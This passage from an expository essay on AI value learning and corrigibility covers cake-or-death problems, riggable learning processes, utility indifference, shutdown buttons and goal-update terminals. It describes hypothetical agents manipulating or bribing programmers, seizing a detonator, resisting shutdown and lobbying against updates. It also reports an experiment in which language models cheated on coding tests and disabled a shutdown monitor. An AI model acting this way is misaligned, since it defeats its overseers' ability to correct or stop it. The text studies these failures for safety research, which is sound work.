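which is the probability it has already. The AI Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a good chance of weak evidence for a claim has to come with a small chance of strong evidence against it. Armstrong adds a comparison with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, roughly that someone who knows what their probabilities will be later should have those probabilities now.

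Replacing h with "u1 is the correct function" gives conservation of expected correctness. If the agent knows that asking would raise the probability of u1 to 1, that probability must already be 1. Three deaths are then worth 0 and a cake is worth 1 whether or not the agent asks, so it gains nothing by not asking. The condition also stops the constants in U from affecting the agent's choices, because they add b1 times the expected probability of u1 and b2 times the expected probability of u2, and no action changes either expected probability.

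The derivation requires "u1 is correct" to have a single probability, which evidence then updates. In the cake-or-death example, the designers' rule assigns that probability separately to worlds in which the agent asks and worlds in which it doesn't. Armstrong's worlds contain only what actually happens. A commenter under *Cake, or death!* suggested defining a world to include what would happen under each of the agent's possible strategies, including what the programmer would say if asked. Under that definition, an agent that knows the answer is "cake" knows that it is in a "cake" world even if it never asks, and the problem goes away.

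According to *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified*, the condition would hold automatically if morality were real and objective; otherwise, designers have to aim for it. A commenter on it pointed out that morality would probably have to be immutable as well. That seems right, because the agent can change some objective facts, such as whether the oven is on.

### Statements that mix values and facts

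Armstrong calls this kind of manipulation motivated value selection. An agent that learns by asking questions can do this by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, or phrasing the question to get the answer it wants. In extreme cases, it can bribe or threaten them, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answer.

Armstrong's 2015 paper sets two conditions for an agent to have no motive to do any of this. The agent must judge its future acts by the values it will have when it performs them, which the corrected value-loading formula ensures. It must also satisfy conservation of expected correctness, which he calls conservation of expected ethics. But he also shows that an agent can meet both conditions and still want to avoid the truth.

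Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out whether cakes or deaths are the easy option only before it acts. Each utility function has a probability of one half, so the agent expects to make three of whatever is easy, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A reliable source then offers to tell it that the correct value is the hard one. If the agent hears this, it will make one of the hard thing, worth 1, so it would rather not hear it. Conservation of expected correctness doesn't prevent this, because the example is symmetric between cakes and deaths, and the probability of each function is one half with or without the statement.

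What the statement does change is the probability of a function given some other fact. If cakes turn out to be easy, an agent that has heard the statement gives u1 a probability of 0, and an agent that hasn't gives it one half. Armstrong's stronger condition rules this out by requiring, for every action a, every function u and every fact h,

Expectation of p(C(u) | h, a) = p(C(u) | h).

An agent that meets this condition already knows, before it hears the instruction, that it will make the hard thing, so it has no reason to avoid hearing it. It still seeks information about its values, but only to make better decisions. If it had no power over the world, it wouldn't care whether its values changed.

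Armstrong thought this condition was new but wasn't sure it was usable, because he didn't know how to build an agent that satisfies it. He suspected that designers might have to restrict the facts it covers. Designers may also want to give a young agent extra reward for learning its values, so that it seeks them out. That reward violates the condition, and the agent may then avoid anyone likely to contradict its earlier teachers. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, treats motivated value selection as one case of a wider problem, inconsistency between an agent's utility function and the definition of that function.

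### Rigging and influencing

It's easy to write a rule that looks like learning but still gives the agent a reason to cheat. *Learning and manipulating learning* uses the old puzzle of two guards, one who lies and one who tells the truth. An AI must find out whether people prefer cake or death. Under one rule, it waits until it is 99% sure which guard is truthful, then accepts that guard's answer. Suppose it is 98% sure, expects the truthful guard to say "cake", and could produce deaths much more easily than cake. It now has a reason to stop investigating. It could also use the delay to get control of the guard and force the answer "death", because it doesn't have to accept any answer until it is 99% sure.

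*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives exact definitions for telling such rules apart. In its model, the agent acts and observes for a fixed number of steps, producing a complete history h. A reward function R assigns a number to every complete history, so it serves as a utility function. A learning process is any rule that assigns probabilities p(R | h) to reward functions after each complete history. The environment μ determines how likely each observation is after each action, and the agent starts with a prior over environments.

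A learning process is uninfluenceable if some assignment of probabilities p(R | μ) makes

p(R | h) = Σ over environments μ of p(R | μ) × p(μ | h)

true for every R and h. In other words, the environment determines how likely each function is to be correct, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about the environment.

A process is unriggable if the agent's policy does not change the expected reward function. This expectation is an average that weights each reward function R by p(R | h) and each history h by its probability under the policy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the agent's probabilities for environments obey conservation of expected evidence, and its probabilities for reward functions are averages over environments.

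Armstrong and his colleagues illustrate this with a child choosing between banking, which brings a reward of 10, and medicine, which brings 1. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever reward function that parent names. The rule stays the same, but its classification depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| The child's belief | If it asks its mother | If it asks its father | Learning process |
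|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with even odds on each career | Even odds | Even odds | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Even odds | Even odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

In the middle row, no assignment of correct functions to environments fits the rule. In one environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from its mother becomes certain of banking, and a child who hears "doctor" from its father becomes certain of medicine. This environment is still possible in both cases, so banking and medicine must both be correct in it.

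That row satisfies conservation of expected correctness but fails Armstrong's stronger condition because, given what each parent would say, the choice of parent can decide the career. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* likewise links rigging to the agent that refuses to hear a known answer, and influence to the problem with mixed statements. It describes an uninfluenceable process as one that is unriggable given all the background information about the universe.

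An agent that can influence its reward without rigging it can still do harm. Armstrong and his colleagues describe an agent that will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss, and is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can press a button that makes it rewarded if the other side wins instead. Whether or not it presses the button, its chance of being rewarded for a white victory is one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent still presses the button, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

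An uninfluenceable process does not always prevent this. Armstrong and his colleagues prove that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a different set of environments, with the same probabilities of observations and the same average reward function after every complete history. The two processes therefore lead to the same optimal behaviour. Suppose a hidden coin toss has already settled which colour the chess-playing agent should want to win. If the agent leaves the button alone, it plays that colour, and if it presses the button, it plays the other one. The process is now uninfluenceable, but observations and rewards have the same probabilities as before, so the agent still presses the button and throws the game.

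The two kinds of process behave differently when new information arrives. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* returns to the example of the parents, with a robot in place of the child, and supposes that the robot finds a parent's diary before asking. If the diary shows that the mother will say "banker", asking her makes banking certain, while asking the father still leaves even odds. The process was unriggable only because the two ways the parents could disagree happened to be equally likely. In the post's comparison case, a ghost with its own opinion about the robot's career possesses whichever parent the robot asks. The ghost's diary would shift the odds equally for both parents, so that process stays unriggable.

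### The cost of a riggable process

The freedom to choose each reward function's scale also matters in another theorem from *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. A policy sacrifices reward with certainty if another policy is guaranteed to do better under every reward function the agent might learn. An agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses such a policy. For any riggable process, there is some relabelling of the reward functions under which the agent does choose one. The relabelling must preserve weighted averages, and changing the scales and constants of separate functions is one way to do it. So if a riggable agent avoids such policies under one choice of scales and constants, that is no evidence that its learning process is sound.

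The child in the last row of the table shows how such a loss can happen. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 unit in either career. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get from medicine. Yet asking the father would have been better by 1 unit under both the banker's reward function and the doctor's.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the example in a simulation. The agent starts in a grid four squares wide and three high, with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Reaching the money is worth 10 to a banker, and reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor. Each move reduces the total by 0.1. A standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it meets and gives the two careers equal weight until then. The researchers compared it with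 a "counterfactual" agent, for which the correct function is the one the mother would name if asked. They trained both agents by trial and error, 1,000 times for each set of beliefs.

| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
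| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each either, independently | Asks the father, does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, even odds | Asks the father, does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent wastes four moves getting an answer it already knows. In the second, it behaves like the agent that wouldn't ask about cake. In the third, it asks the father only because he is closer, and half the time he contradicts the mother. Measuring success by the mother's answer favours the agent that follows her, so the third row is weaker evidence against the standard agent than the second, where both parents agree.

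Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by choosing a default policy and asking what the agent would have learned by following it. The counterfactual agent is one example. Suppose an agent is told to maximise the function written in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what someone wrote an hour ago, the agent can't influence it. If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own function. The designers can instead refer to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if they hadn't switched the agent on. The agent can still write a note, but that note is no evidence about what people would otherwise have written.

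Armstrong and his colleagues acknowledge that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running. To avoid that, the designers have to work out a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". An ordinary value-loading agent, whose programmers correct it as they go, probably has a riggable learning process.

A commenter under *Learning and manipulating learning* doubted that uninfluenceability is the right target. Suppose the agent's reward function measures how much its teacher smiles, and nothing the agent does can affect the choice of that function. The learning process is then uninfluenceable, but the agent has a strong motive to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. The example shows that a person who gives the instructions may need protection from the agent even when the agent doesn't care which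 instruction they give. It doesn't refute the theorems, because the agent is manipulating the teacher to satisfy its reward function rather than to change it.

### Does the agent follow a utility function or "a dynamic construct"?

Armstrong first presented the problem with mixed statements in 2014, with different numbers. The agent gets one attempt to make either a cake or a death. The easy task always succeeds, and the hard one succeeds one time in ten. The agent doesn't know which task is easy or which utility function is correct, so it considers the four combinations equally likely.

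| Correct function | Easy task | Expected value of attempting a cake | Expected value of attempting a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 (cakes) | Cake | 1 | 0 |
| u1 (cakes) | Death | 0.1 | 0 |
| u2 (deaths) | Cake | 0 | 0.1 |
| u2 (deaths) | Death | 0 | 1 |

Either attempt has an expected utility of (1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.275. The agent then overhears someone it trusts say that "the true morality is the hard task". This leaves only the two middle rows, and even if the agent learns everything else, its expected utility can't exceed 0.1. Armstrong concluded that the agent would much rather have manipulated or murdered the speaker than heard this.

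A commenter objected that the agent has merely received bad news. Suppose an ordinary agent thinks an action will be worth either 0.1 or 1, and a trusted person says it is worth 0.1. The agent has no reason to wish it had killed that person. It couldn't have expected to lose by listening, because of conservation of expected evidence.

The arithmetic supports the commenter, provided that the agent has one joint prior over all four rows and the speaker will say whichever of the two statements is true. If the hard task is right, each attempt is worth (0.1 + 0) / 2 = 0.05. If the easy task is right, each is worth (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. The agent gives each statement a probability of one half, so before listening it expects

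0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.275,

exactly what it expects without listening. If it can also find out which task is easy before acting, listening is worth 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55, and it should want to hear. If it already knows that a truthful speaker is going to say "the hard task", it has the bad news already, and silencing the speaker won't bring back the other two rows.

Armstrong replied that mixed statements have no such conservation law unless the designers put one in. The key reason, he said, is that value-loading AIs follow "a dynamic construct" instead of a utility function, and this construct lacks some of a utility function's properties. He returned to the cookie example. If his mother says that taking one is wrong, it will become wrong, but until he asks her, he doesn't consider it wrong, even though he knows what she would say. He agreed that this is a stupid way to reason,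 but argued that designers can accidentally build an agent that reasons this way.

His example therefore needs a different update rule from the one the commenter had in mind. Suppose the rule gives each function a probability of one half in every history where nobody has spoken, whichever task is easy. After someone says that the hard task is right, the rule gives all the probability to the function that values the hard task. If the agent knows that the speaker will say this, listening is worth 0.05 and not listening is worth 0.275, so the agent would give up to 0.225 to avoid listening. No joint prior produces this rule, because under a joint prior, knowing what the speaker will say would already have ruled out two of the rows.

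But even this agent maximises a single utility function. Another commenter had already read Dewey's original proposal as one in which the agent follows a utility function throughout. The function is again V, the weighted sum in Dewey's formula, with this rule's probabilities. A cake is worth ½ if nobody spoke. After the statement, it is worth 1 if cakes were hard and 0 if they were easy. These values are the same before and after the agent listens. The agent avoids the speaker because the statement changes which of these outcomes it will get.

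In a later paper, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong and his colleagues define the same kind of weighted sum, which we can call R*, for both riggable and unriggable learning processes. An agent that uses such a process chooses the policy with the highest expected R*. "Dynamic construct" fairly describes a switching agent, which ranks the same histories differently on different days. For an agent that follows the value-loading formula, only the probability of each candidate function changes, and R* already accounts for that.

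Armstrong was right that some properties are lost. An agent that is uncertain about a fixed function never accepts a loss to avoid free information about it, but an agent that maximises R* may accept one to avoid the programmer. In a footnote, he and his colleagues note that you can't tell from R* alone whether the process behind it was riggable. An agent that refuses to ask about cake has the same R* as one whose designers wanted deaths to be worth 1.5 whenever nobody asked.

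## Can the agent be made indifferent to the instruction and still maximise expected utility?

An agent that can influence its programmer may prefer one instruction to another, and no fixed choice of scales and constants prevents this in every situation. The indifference method replaces the fixed constants with an adjustment to the agent's utility, which the agent recalculates whenever its values change. With the right adjustment, the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing the change. But the adjustment depends on what the agent expects and what it can do, so it isn't obvious that the agent still has one utility function.

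### The detonator

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it was turning on humanity. The AI would then have a reason to seize the detonator before doing anything else. Armstrong wanted to remove that reason without having to understand the AI's utility function, which might be too complicated for anyone to follow.

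His method needs a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, that sets off the explosives with very high probability and otherwise leaves the AI intact. Let u be the AI's original utility function. The corrected function u* equals u in worlds where the explosives don't go off. In worlds where they do,

u*(world) = u(world) − E(u | same past, explosion) + E(u | same past, no explosion).

After any given past, an explosion is now worth as much on average as no explosion.

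Suppose rebelling gives the AI a utility of 10 if it survives and 0 if the explosives go off, and seizing the detonator first reduces its utility by 1. Under u, the AI seizes the detonator and then rebels, for a utility of 9. Under u*, rebelling gives it 10 even if the explosives go off, so it leaves the detonator alone. It still rebels, but the person in the room can destroy it with the explosives.

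The correction uses expectations calculated from the AI's initial probabilities, and these expectations don't change as it learns. So u*, like u, assigns each world a single fixed number, and Armstrong describes the result as a utility maximising agent. He preferred a quantum measurement because the AI can't find out its result in advance. If the AI could become certain that the explosives would go off, the correction would require the expected utility of impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero.

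### Paying for a change of values

In *Proper value learning through indifference*, a 2014 LessWrong post, Armstrong applied the same idea to agents whose values change. He started with the compensation a person would need to change jobs, which is the difference in value between the old job and the new one. Similarly, the compensation Gandhi would need to become a mass murderer is the difference, by his present values, between what he would do as himself and what he would do as a murderer. Designers can compensate an artificial agent directly in utility.

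Let v count deaths and w count cakes, and suppose the agent follows v and can cause three deaths or make one cake. If it keeps v, it will cause three deaths, worth 3 under v. If its values change to w, it will bake, which is worth 0 under v. By its old values the change costs 3 units, so the obvious payment is

E(v | v stays) − E(v | v changes to w) = 3 − 0 = 3.

This amount correctly compensates an agent that keeps judging by v. But after the change, this agent's total is w plus the compensation, or 1 + 3 = 4, whereas it would have been 3 had the agent kept v. The agent would therefore give up as much as 1 unit to have its values changed. Armstrong noticed the problem by considering a change from v to v − 10. This change doesn't affect what the agent does, so the agent receives no compensation, yet it ends up 10 units worse off and will resist the change.

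He therefore subtracted the new function's expected value instead:

E(v | v stays) − E(w | v changes to w) = 3 − 1 = 2.

The total after the change is now 1 + 2 = 3, the same as without it. The payment adjusts to whatever the agent can do at the time:

| Deaths it can cause | Cakes it can make | Total if v stays | Payment for changing to w | Total after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
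| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | −2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A second oven no longer makes the agent prefer to hear "cake", and the agent has no reason to seek or avoid the instruction. If bribing the programmer uses up resources worth 0.1 units under v, the bribe lowers the agent's total from 3 to 2.9 whatever the programmer then says.

If the agent's values are certain to change, "v stays" is impossible. Armstrong handles this by sending the instruction through a random process that has, say, a 1 in 10^100 chance of blocking it. The agent can then calculate what it would have done if its values had stayed the same, although in practice they will change.

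Before the change, the agent behaves as if its values will stay the same. Armstrong acknowledges in his 2015 paper that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now. If burning all the flour on Monday raised v by 0.01, the agent would burn it, even if it knew it would want to bake on Tuesday. A commenter on the 2014 post pointed out that an agent obeying a conservation law for values would start acting on w as soon as it expected to adopt w. Armstrong agreed and said he had only achieved a weaker condition, that the agent doesn't care whether its values change.

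Another commenter explained that this might still be useful because nobody yet knows how to define a true utility function that the AI's actions can't affect. Learning about such a function would be safer, but it is much easier to tell an AI early in its development to follow the contents of an input field, and the compensating utility keeps it from trying to control what people type there.

### Corrections that leave decisions alone

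The payments rely on a simple lemma about expected utility. Suppose the designers add a term T to a utility function u. For every action a,

E(u + T | a) = E(u | a) + E(T | a).

If no available action can change the expectation of T, adding T changes every action's score by the same amount, so the agent's decision stays the same. T can still vary with events, and its expectation can differ from one decision to the next.

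Armstrong illustrated the lemma with a choice between $49 for certain and a coin toss that pays nothing on heads and $100 on tails. Let u be the amount of money in dollars. The toss has an expected value of $50, so the agent takes it. After the toss, a correction cancels the agent's good or bad luck. If e is what the agent knew before and f is the new evidence,

T(e, f) = E(u | e) − E(u | e, f).

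| Situation | u | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the sure money | $49 | $0 | $49 |
| Takes the bet, before the toss | $50 (expected) | $0 (expected) | $50 |
| Takes the bet, heads | $0 | +$50 | $50 |
| Takes the bet, tails | $100 | −$50 | $50 |

The correction is equally likely to be plus or minus $50, so its expected value is zero when the agent chooses, and the agent still takes the bet. The new evidence has to come from outside the agent. If the agent also received a correction for its own choices, turning down the bet would bring it an extra dollar, so it would no longer have a reason to prefer the bet.

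Subtracting E(w | v changes to w) in the payment for a change of values has the same effect. Before the change, the agent expects w minus this amount to be zero whatever it does, so only E(v | v stays) affects its decisions. After the change, the payment is a constant, so only w affects them.

To make the agent indifferent, the designers must calculate the payment from the agent's own expectations. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, point out that this holds even if the agent's estimate of how the world works is wrong. Suppose the designers think the agent can make only one cake and fix the payment at 2, but the agent knows about a second oven. It expects a total of 2 + 2 = 4 after the change and only 3 without it, so it will try to bring the change about.

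### Does the compensated agent have one utility function?

In the coin-toss example, the totals don't form a utility function over money, because an agent left with $0 after losing the bet has a total of $50, while an agent that never had any money or bet has a total of $0. Yet by the lemma, the corrected agent makes the same choices as an agent that maximises expected money. Since the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem concerns choices, u is the corrected agent's utility function, whatever other numbers its program calculates.

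When values change, neither v nor w fits the agent's choices both before and after. Suppose the programmer says "cake" and the agent makes one cake. Its total utility, including compensation, is 3 if it believed it could otherwise have caused three deaths, and 5 if it believed it could have caused five. The combined utility function would give 1 in both cases, because the instruction and the cake are the same. The compensated agent's total therefore depends on what it believed it could have caused, as well as on the instruction and the physical result.

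The agent's total utility can still be a function of its complete history. If the agent starts with fixed probabilities and updates them by a fixed rule, its history determines what it believed when its values changed. If its later policy is also fixed, each complete history has one total utility. Armstrong's 2010 version achieves this by calculating all its expectations from the initial probabilities. Alternatively, the designers can include the agent's beliefs and abilities in the outcome, just as they included the programmer's words.

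This function may rank histories in a surprising order. Suppose that on Monday the agent values only chocolate cake, and knows that on Tuesday the programmer will make it value only lemon cake. A lemon cake is already on order. Under either function, changing the order reduces utility by 0.1 on Monday or 0.2 on Tuesday, and getting the preferred cake adds 1.

| | Leaves the order alone on Monday | Changes it to chocolate on Monday |
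|---|---|---|
| Value by the old function if it had stayed | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Value by the new function | 1 | 0.7 |
| Payment | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.9 |

If the agent leaves the order alone and its values don't change, it will switch to chocolate on Tuesday, which gives 0.8. Switching on Monday gives 0.9. The compensated agent therefore orders chocolate on Monday and switches back to lemon on Tuesday, losing 0.3 units and ending up with the cake it had originally ordered. The combined agent would leave the order alone.

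The compensated agent does this because it gives the wasteful history a higher total, so by its own ranking it makes no mistake. But if outcomes include only the instruction, the cake and the losses, no single utility function fits its choices, because it accepts a larger loss for the same cake on Monday and would avoid one on Tuesday. Unlike the switching agent, it usefully won't accept a loss to make Monday's chocolate order irrevocable. It plans for the case where its values stay the same, and in that case a lock would add nothing.

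One commenter on *Proper value learning through indifference* worried that this agent would let anybody replace v, or might even overwrite v itself to free up memory, since v was not its true utility function in the von Neumann-Morgenstern sense. Armstrong answered that the agent maximises U, the total that includes compensation for changes to v. Only changes that the designers have specified trigger compensation, so the agent will resist others. He also said that every value-loading agent he had considered, except those that fail the simplest cake-or-death problem, was equivalent to an updateless agent with one fixed utility function. He doubted that this was a useful way to think about them, since the same description fits agents that avoid asking about their values.

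A commenter also objected that the payments amount to giving the agent a false belief, a prior of 99.99999% that its values will never change. Armstrong replied that the agent knows the change is coming but can't gain anything from knowing it. The commenter wasn't satisfied, because Armstrong hadn't given any situation in which this agent would behave differently from one with the false belief.

Armstrong and O'Rourke later proved a result that supports the commenter's point about behaviour. It applies to events whose probability the agent can't influence, such as a coin landing heads. An agent that is certain of tails will bet on tails at any odds. An agent that knows the coin is fair, but receives a fixed reward on heads whatever it bets, will make the same bets, because losing them doesn't reduce its reward. An observer can't tell from the bets alone whether an agent has false beliefs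 or an odd utility function. The difference still matters to designers, because an agent with accurate beliefs can also use them for other purposes.

### The shutdown button

The indifference method also applies to an agent with only two utility functions, one for normal work and one for shutting down. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked how to make such an agent cooperate with its creators when they try to correct it. The Arbital article *Utility indifference* calls switching between the two functions the most basic form of value learning from observation.

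Suppose the normal function counts cakes, and the agent expects to make ten. The shutdown function gives 1 if the agent shuts down and 0 if it doesn't. The agent follows the normal function unless somebody presses the button, so a press reduces its expected total from 10 to 1. It will give up as much as 9 units to prevent the press. If the designers raise the value of shutting down to 20, it will give up as much as 10 units to have somebody press the button. The correction is

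E(normal function | no press) − E(shutdown function | press) = 10 − 1 = 9,

which makes the total 10 with or without a press.

Indifference to the button being pressed gives the agent no reason to look after the button. If the agent could use the button's metal to make another tin and bake 11 cakes instead of 10, it will take the button apart, because it prefers more cakes. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) lists this among the concerns Soares and his co-authors raised about stop buttons. The agent might also build other agents without stop buttons, or fail to protect its own button against attack, bribery or blackmail.

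*Corrigibility* analyses the problem in terms of utility functions and concludes that no proposal yet satisfies all its requirements. According to *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, that paper's results are straightforward consequences of expected utility maximisation. This fits the cake tin example, in which the agent dismantles the button because it is maximising expected utility and its utility function gives the button no value.

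The compensatory reward can also fail if the designers calculate it at the wrong point. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a version where shutting down brings the reward the agent expects once it has reached the button. The agent may still do better by taking a detour around the button, and will accept shutdown only if the detour would lose it more reward than it gains. Basing the compensation on what the agent would have received by avoiding shutdown might fix this.

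*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims more broadly that no single reward function can meet all five of the original conditions in every environment of a certain kind. The conditions are that the agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, neither prevents nor causes a press, passes these traits on to any agents it creates, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. Each environment of this kind includes an action that replaces all later rewards with a very large constant. An agent has reason to take this action only if it counts the replacement rewards as its own. The claim does not rule out a reward function that works in a particular environment.

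Full indifference may not be desirable. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that agents not cause shutdown requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to stop it. An indifferent agent has no reason to encourage this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a shutdown instruction part of every act, but lets the agent's preferences be incomplete.

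### The robot with the wristbands

Armstrong and O'Rourke compared several indifference methods using a robot at a concert. The robot first decides who gets a wristband showing that they are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks. Half the attendees are old enough, and each looks the right age with probability 2/3. The robot loses 1 unit each time it asks for identification. Humans check 1% of the decisions it makes without asking, and it loses 1 unit for each mistake they find. At the bar, it gains 1 unit for serving somebody with a wristband and loses 1 for serving somebody without one.

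If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, it can expect about 0.50 units per attendee. If it gives them to everybody, it can expect 0.99, because it can then sell more drinks and humans rarely catch its mistakes. So it gives everybody a wristband. The wristband is in effect an instruction that the robot at the door writes for the robot at the bar.

One solution uses a default policy, as the counterfactual agent did. It rewards the robot according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. The robot then serves the people it believes are old enough. But the actual wristband is only evidence of somebody's age, so this method is unsuitable if people want to control the robot with real instructions.

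Another solution is to count drinks only when a human has checked the customer's identification. The robot gains 1 unit for serving a customer with valid identification and loses 1 for serving one without. It often doesn't know whom the humans have checked, so it acts as if every customer were a test and again serves only people it believes are old enough. Under both solutions, once the designers have chosen a model of the world, the robot's reward is a fixed function of its complete history, so by the theorem it is an expected utility maximiser over those histories.

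The closest method to Armstrong's payments rewards the robot for assigning wristbands correctly at the door, then switches it to the reward for serving drinks. At the switch, it receives a correction:

C = best expected reward under the old function − expected reward under the new function, given the robot's own policy.

The correction cancels whatever the robot would gain from handing out extra wristbands, so the robot gives them only to people who look old enough and afterwards serves anyone who has one.

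C depends on the robot's own policy, so nobody can calculate the reward for a history without knowing how the robot would act. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the total a "pseudo-reward" and warn that it isn't stable, because the robot wouldn't gain or lose any expected reward by deleting the correction. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new function, so that the robot has a small reason to keep the correction. They describe all these agents as maximising expected reward, or expected pseudo-reward in this last case, and don't call them expected utility maximisers.

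### An input terminal for new goals

Holtman does use the language of utility maximisation. His agent has a "container" reward function that never changes and a "payload" reward function that people can replace through an input terminal. When they upload a new payload, the container function adds a balancing term:

value of continuing with the old payload − value of continuing with the new one.

The agent maximises the expected sum of its container rewards, giving less weight to later ones.

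Holtman tested the design in a simulated car factory. At first, the payload gives 2 units for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After the agent's sixth action, people upload a payload that gives −2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. At every step the agent can build ten cars of either kind, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby against the update. Without the balancing term, the agent lobbies if lobbying is effective enough, and can even prevent the update permanently. With the term, it never lobbies, however effective lobbying is.

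In a second simulation, people attack the factory and disable its petrol-car machinery if the update doesn't seem to work. The update does work, but the balancing term still includes the value of an imagined future in which the agent ignores the update and keeps building petrol cars. The attack makes this future less valuable, so the agent may gain by delaying the real update. The agent lobbied when each lobbying action delayed the update by 0.4 to 0.8 steps, but not when each delayed it by a full step or more.

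The agent also behaves as if its current payload will last forever, which Holtman calls bureaucratic blindness. In one simulation, it stopped work just before the update to build extra machinery for petrol cars, which it never used. In another, it skipped maintenance on its electric-car machinery, which broke down after the update. Holtman compares the agent to a government office that keeps paying subsidies under a failed policy until the day the policy changes. He suggests adding penalties to the payload so that the agent does the maintenance.

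The container function is the clearest example of a single utility function for an agent with changing instructions. Its inputs include the current payload and the previous one, so the instruction is part of the outcome being valued. But the balancing term also depends on the probabilities in the agent's model of the world, so two agents with the same payloads but different models have different container functions. Holtman therefore defines a utility function for each set of beliefs, and in his model the agent's beliefs are correct.

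### Goals that accept updates

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, criticises Holtman's method for working only if the model leaves out the agent itself or the signals that update it. That seems too strong, since Holtman's model includes the input signal. Holtman's proof of indifference does require that the signal affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions, but he also describes a learning agent that doesn't need this condition.

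Hudson's own method lets the agent refuse updates without losing utility, then rewards it for accepting them. For example, an agent could walk straight to a target, passing a tile that may send a shutdown request, or first detour to press a button that disables such requests. If reaching the target adds 10 utility, the detour subtracts 1, and the tile sends a request half the time, the agent does best under the original goal by walking straight to the target and refusing any request.

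The transformed goal gives each action the value it would have had with refusal, whether or not the agent refuses, plus a small bonus for accepting. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Walks straight there, refuses requests | 10 | 10 |
| Walks straight there, accepts requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Presses the button first, refuses requests | 9 | 9 |
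| Presses the button first, accepts requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now walks straight to the target and shuts down if it receives a request. It doesn't press the button, because its reward is set by a prediction in which it could already protect itself by refusing, without losing any reward. For this to work, disrupting updates by other means must reduce its reward at least slightly. The agent must also be myopic, meaning it considers only the reward for its present action. Otherwise it would have a reason to protect its future rewards from an update.

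Hudson tried a version of this on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their prompts. The models were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. Models told simply to pass the tests disabled the monitor 73% of the time when they knew they could. Models given the transformed goal did so 1% of the time, although they tried to cheat about as often. This is weak evidence that the models were maximising the function described in the prompt. Hudson also trained agents on the transformed rewards in simple grid worlds. These agents usually accepted shutdown, while standard agents almost never behaved as intended.

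Hudson writes about goals and expected discounted rewards, and doesn't call the agent an expected utility maximiser. At each step the agent does maximise a function of the current situation and the chosen action. The function accounts for later events only through a prediction, made as if the agent would refuse updates, and the agent receives its reward before it carries out the action. To apply the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, we would have to count the situation and the action as the outcome. Unlike Dewey's function for an arbitrary agent, this function comes from a goal that the designers chose beforehand.

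In Hudson's framework, an agent is fully indifferent to interruption if letting people interrupt an action partway through doesn't affect its choices. Hudson proves that, if the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, it can be indifferent in this way only if its reward depends on what it chooses to do and not on what happens as a result.

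## Can the agent do without a single utility function and lose nothing?

An agent that receives compensation for a change of values starts with one utility function and later gets another. Another agent might start with no preference between a chocolate cake and a lemon cake, and acquire one only when the programmer supplies it or when the agent has to choose. Until then it violates the completeness axiom, so by the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem no single utility function represents its preferences over cakes. Armstrong thought such an agent could avoid every pointless loss while gradually coming to resemble an expected utility maximiser. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that an agent can avoid such losses without ever completing its preferences.

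### How the unlosing agent chooses

Besides its rough starting preferences, Armstrong's unlosing agent keeps a record of every decision it has made and of the utility functions compatible with those decisions. A function is compatible if an agent maximising its expected value would have made all the same decisions. At the start, every function is compatible. Armstrong then gives the agent a procedure for each new decision:

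1. It rules out any option that would leave no compatible function.
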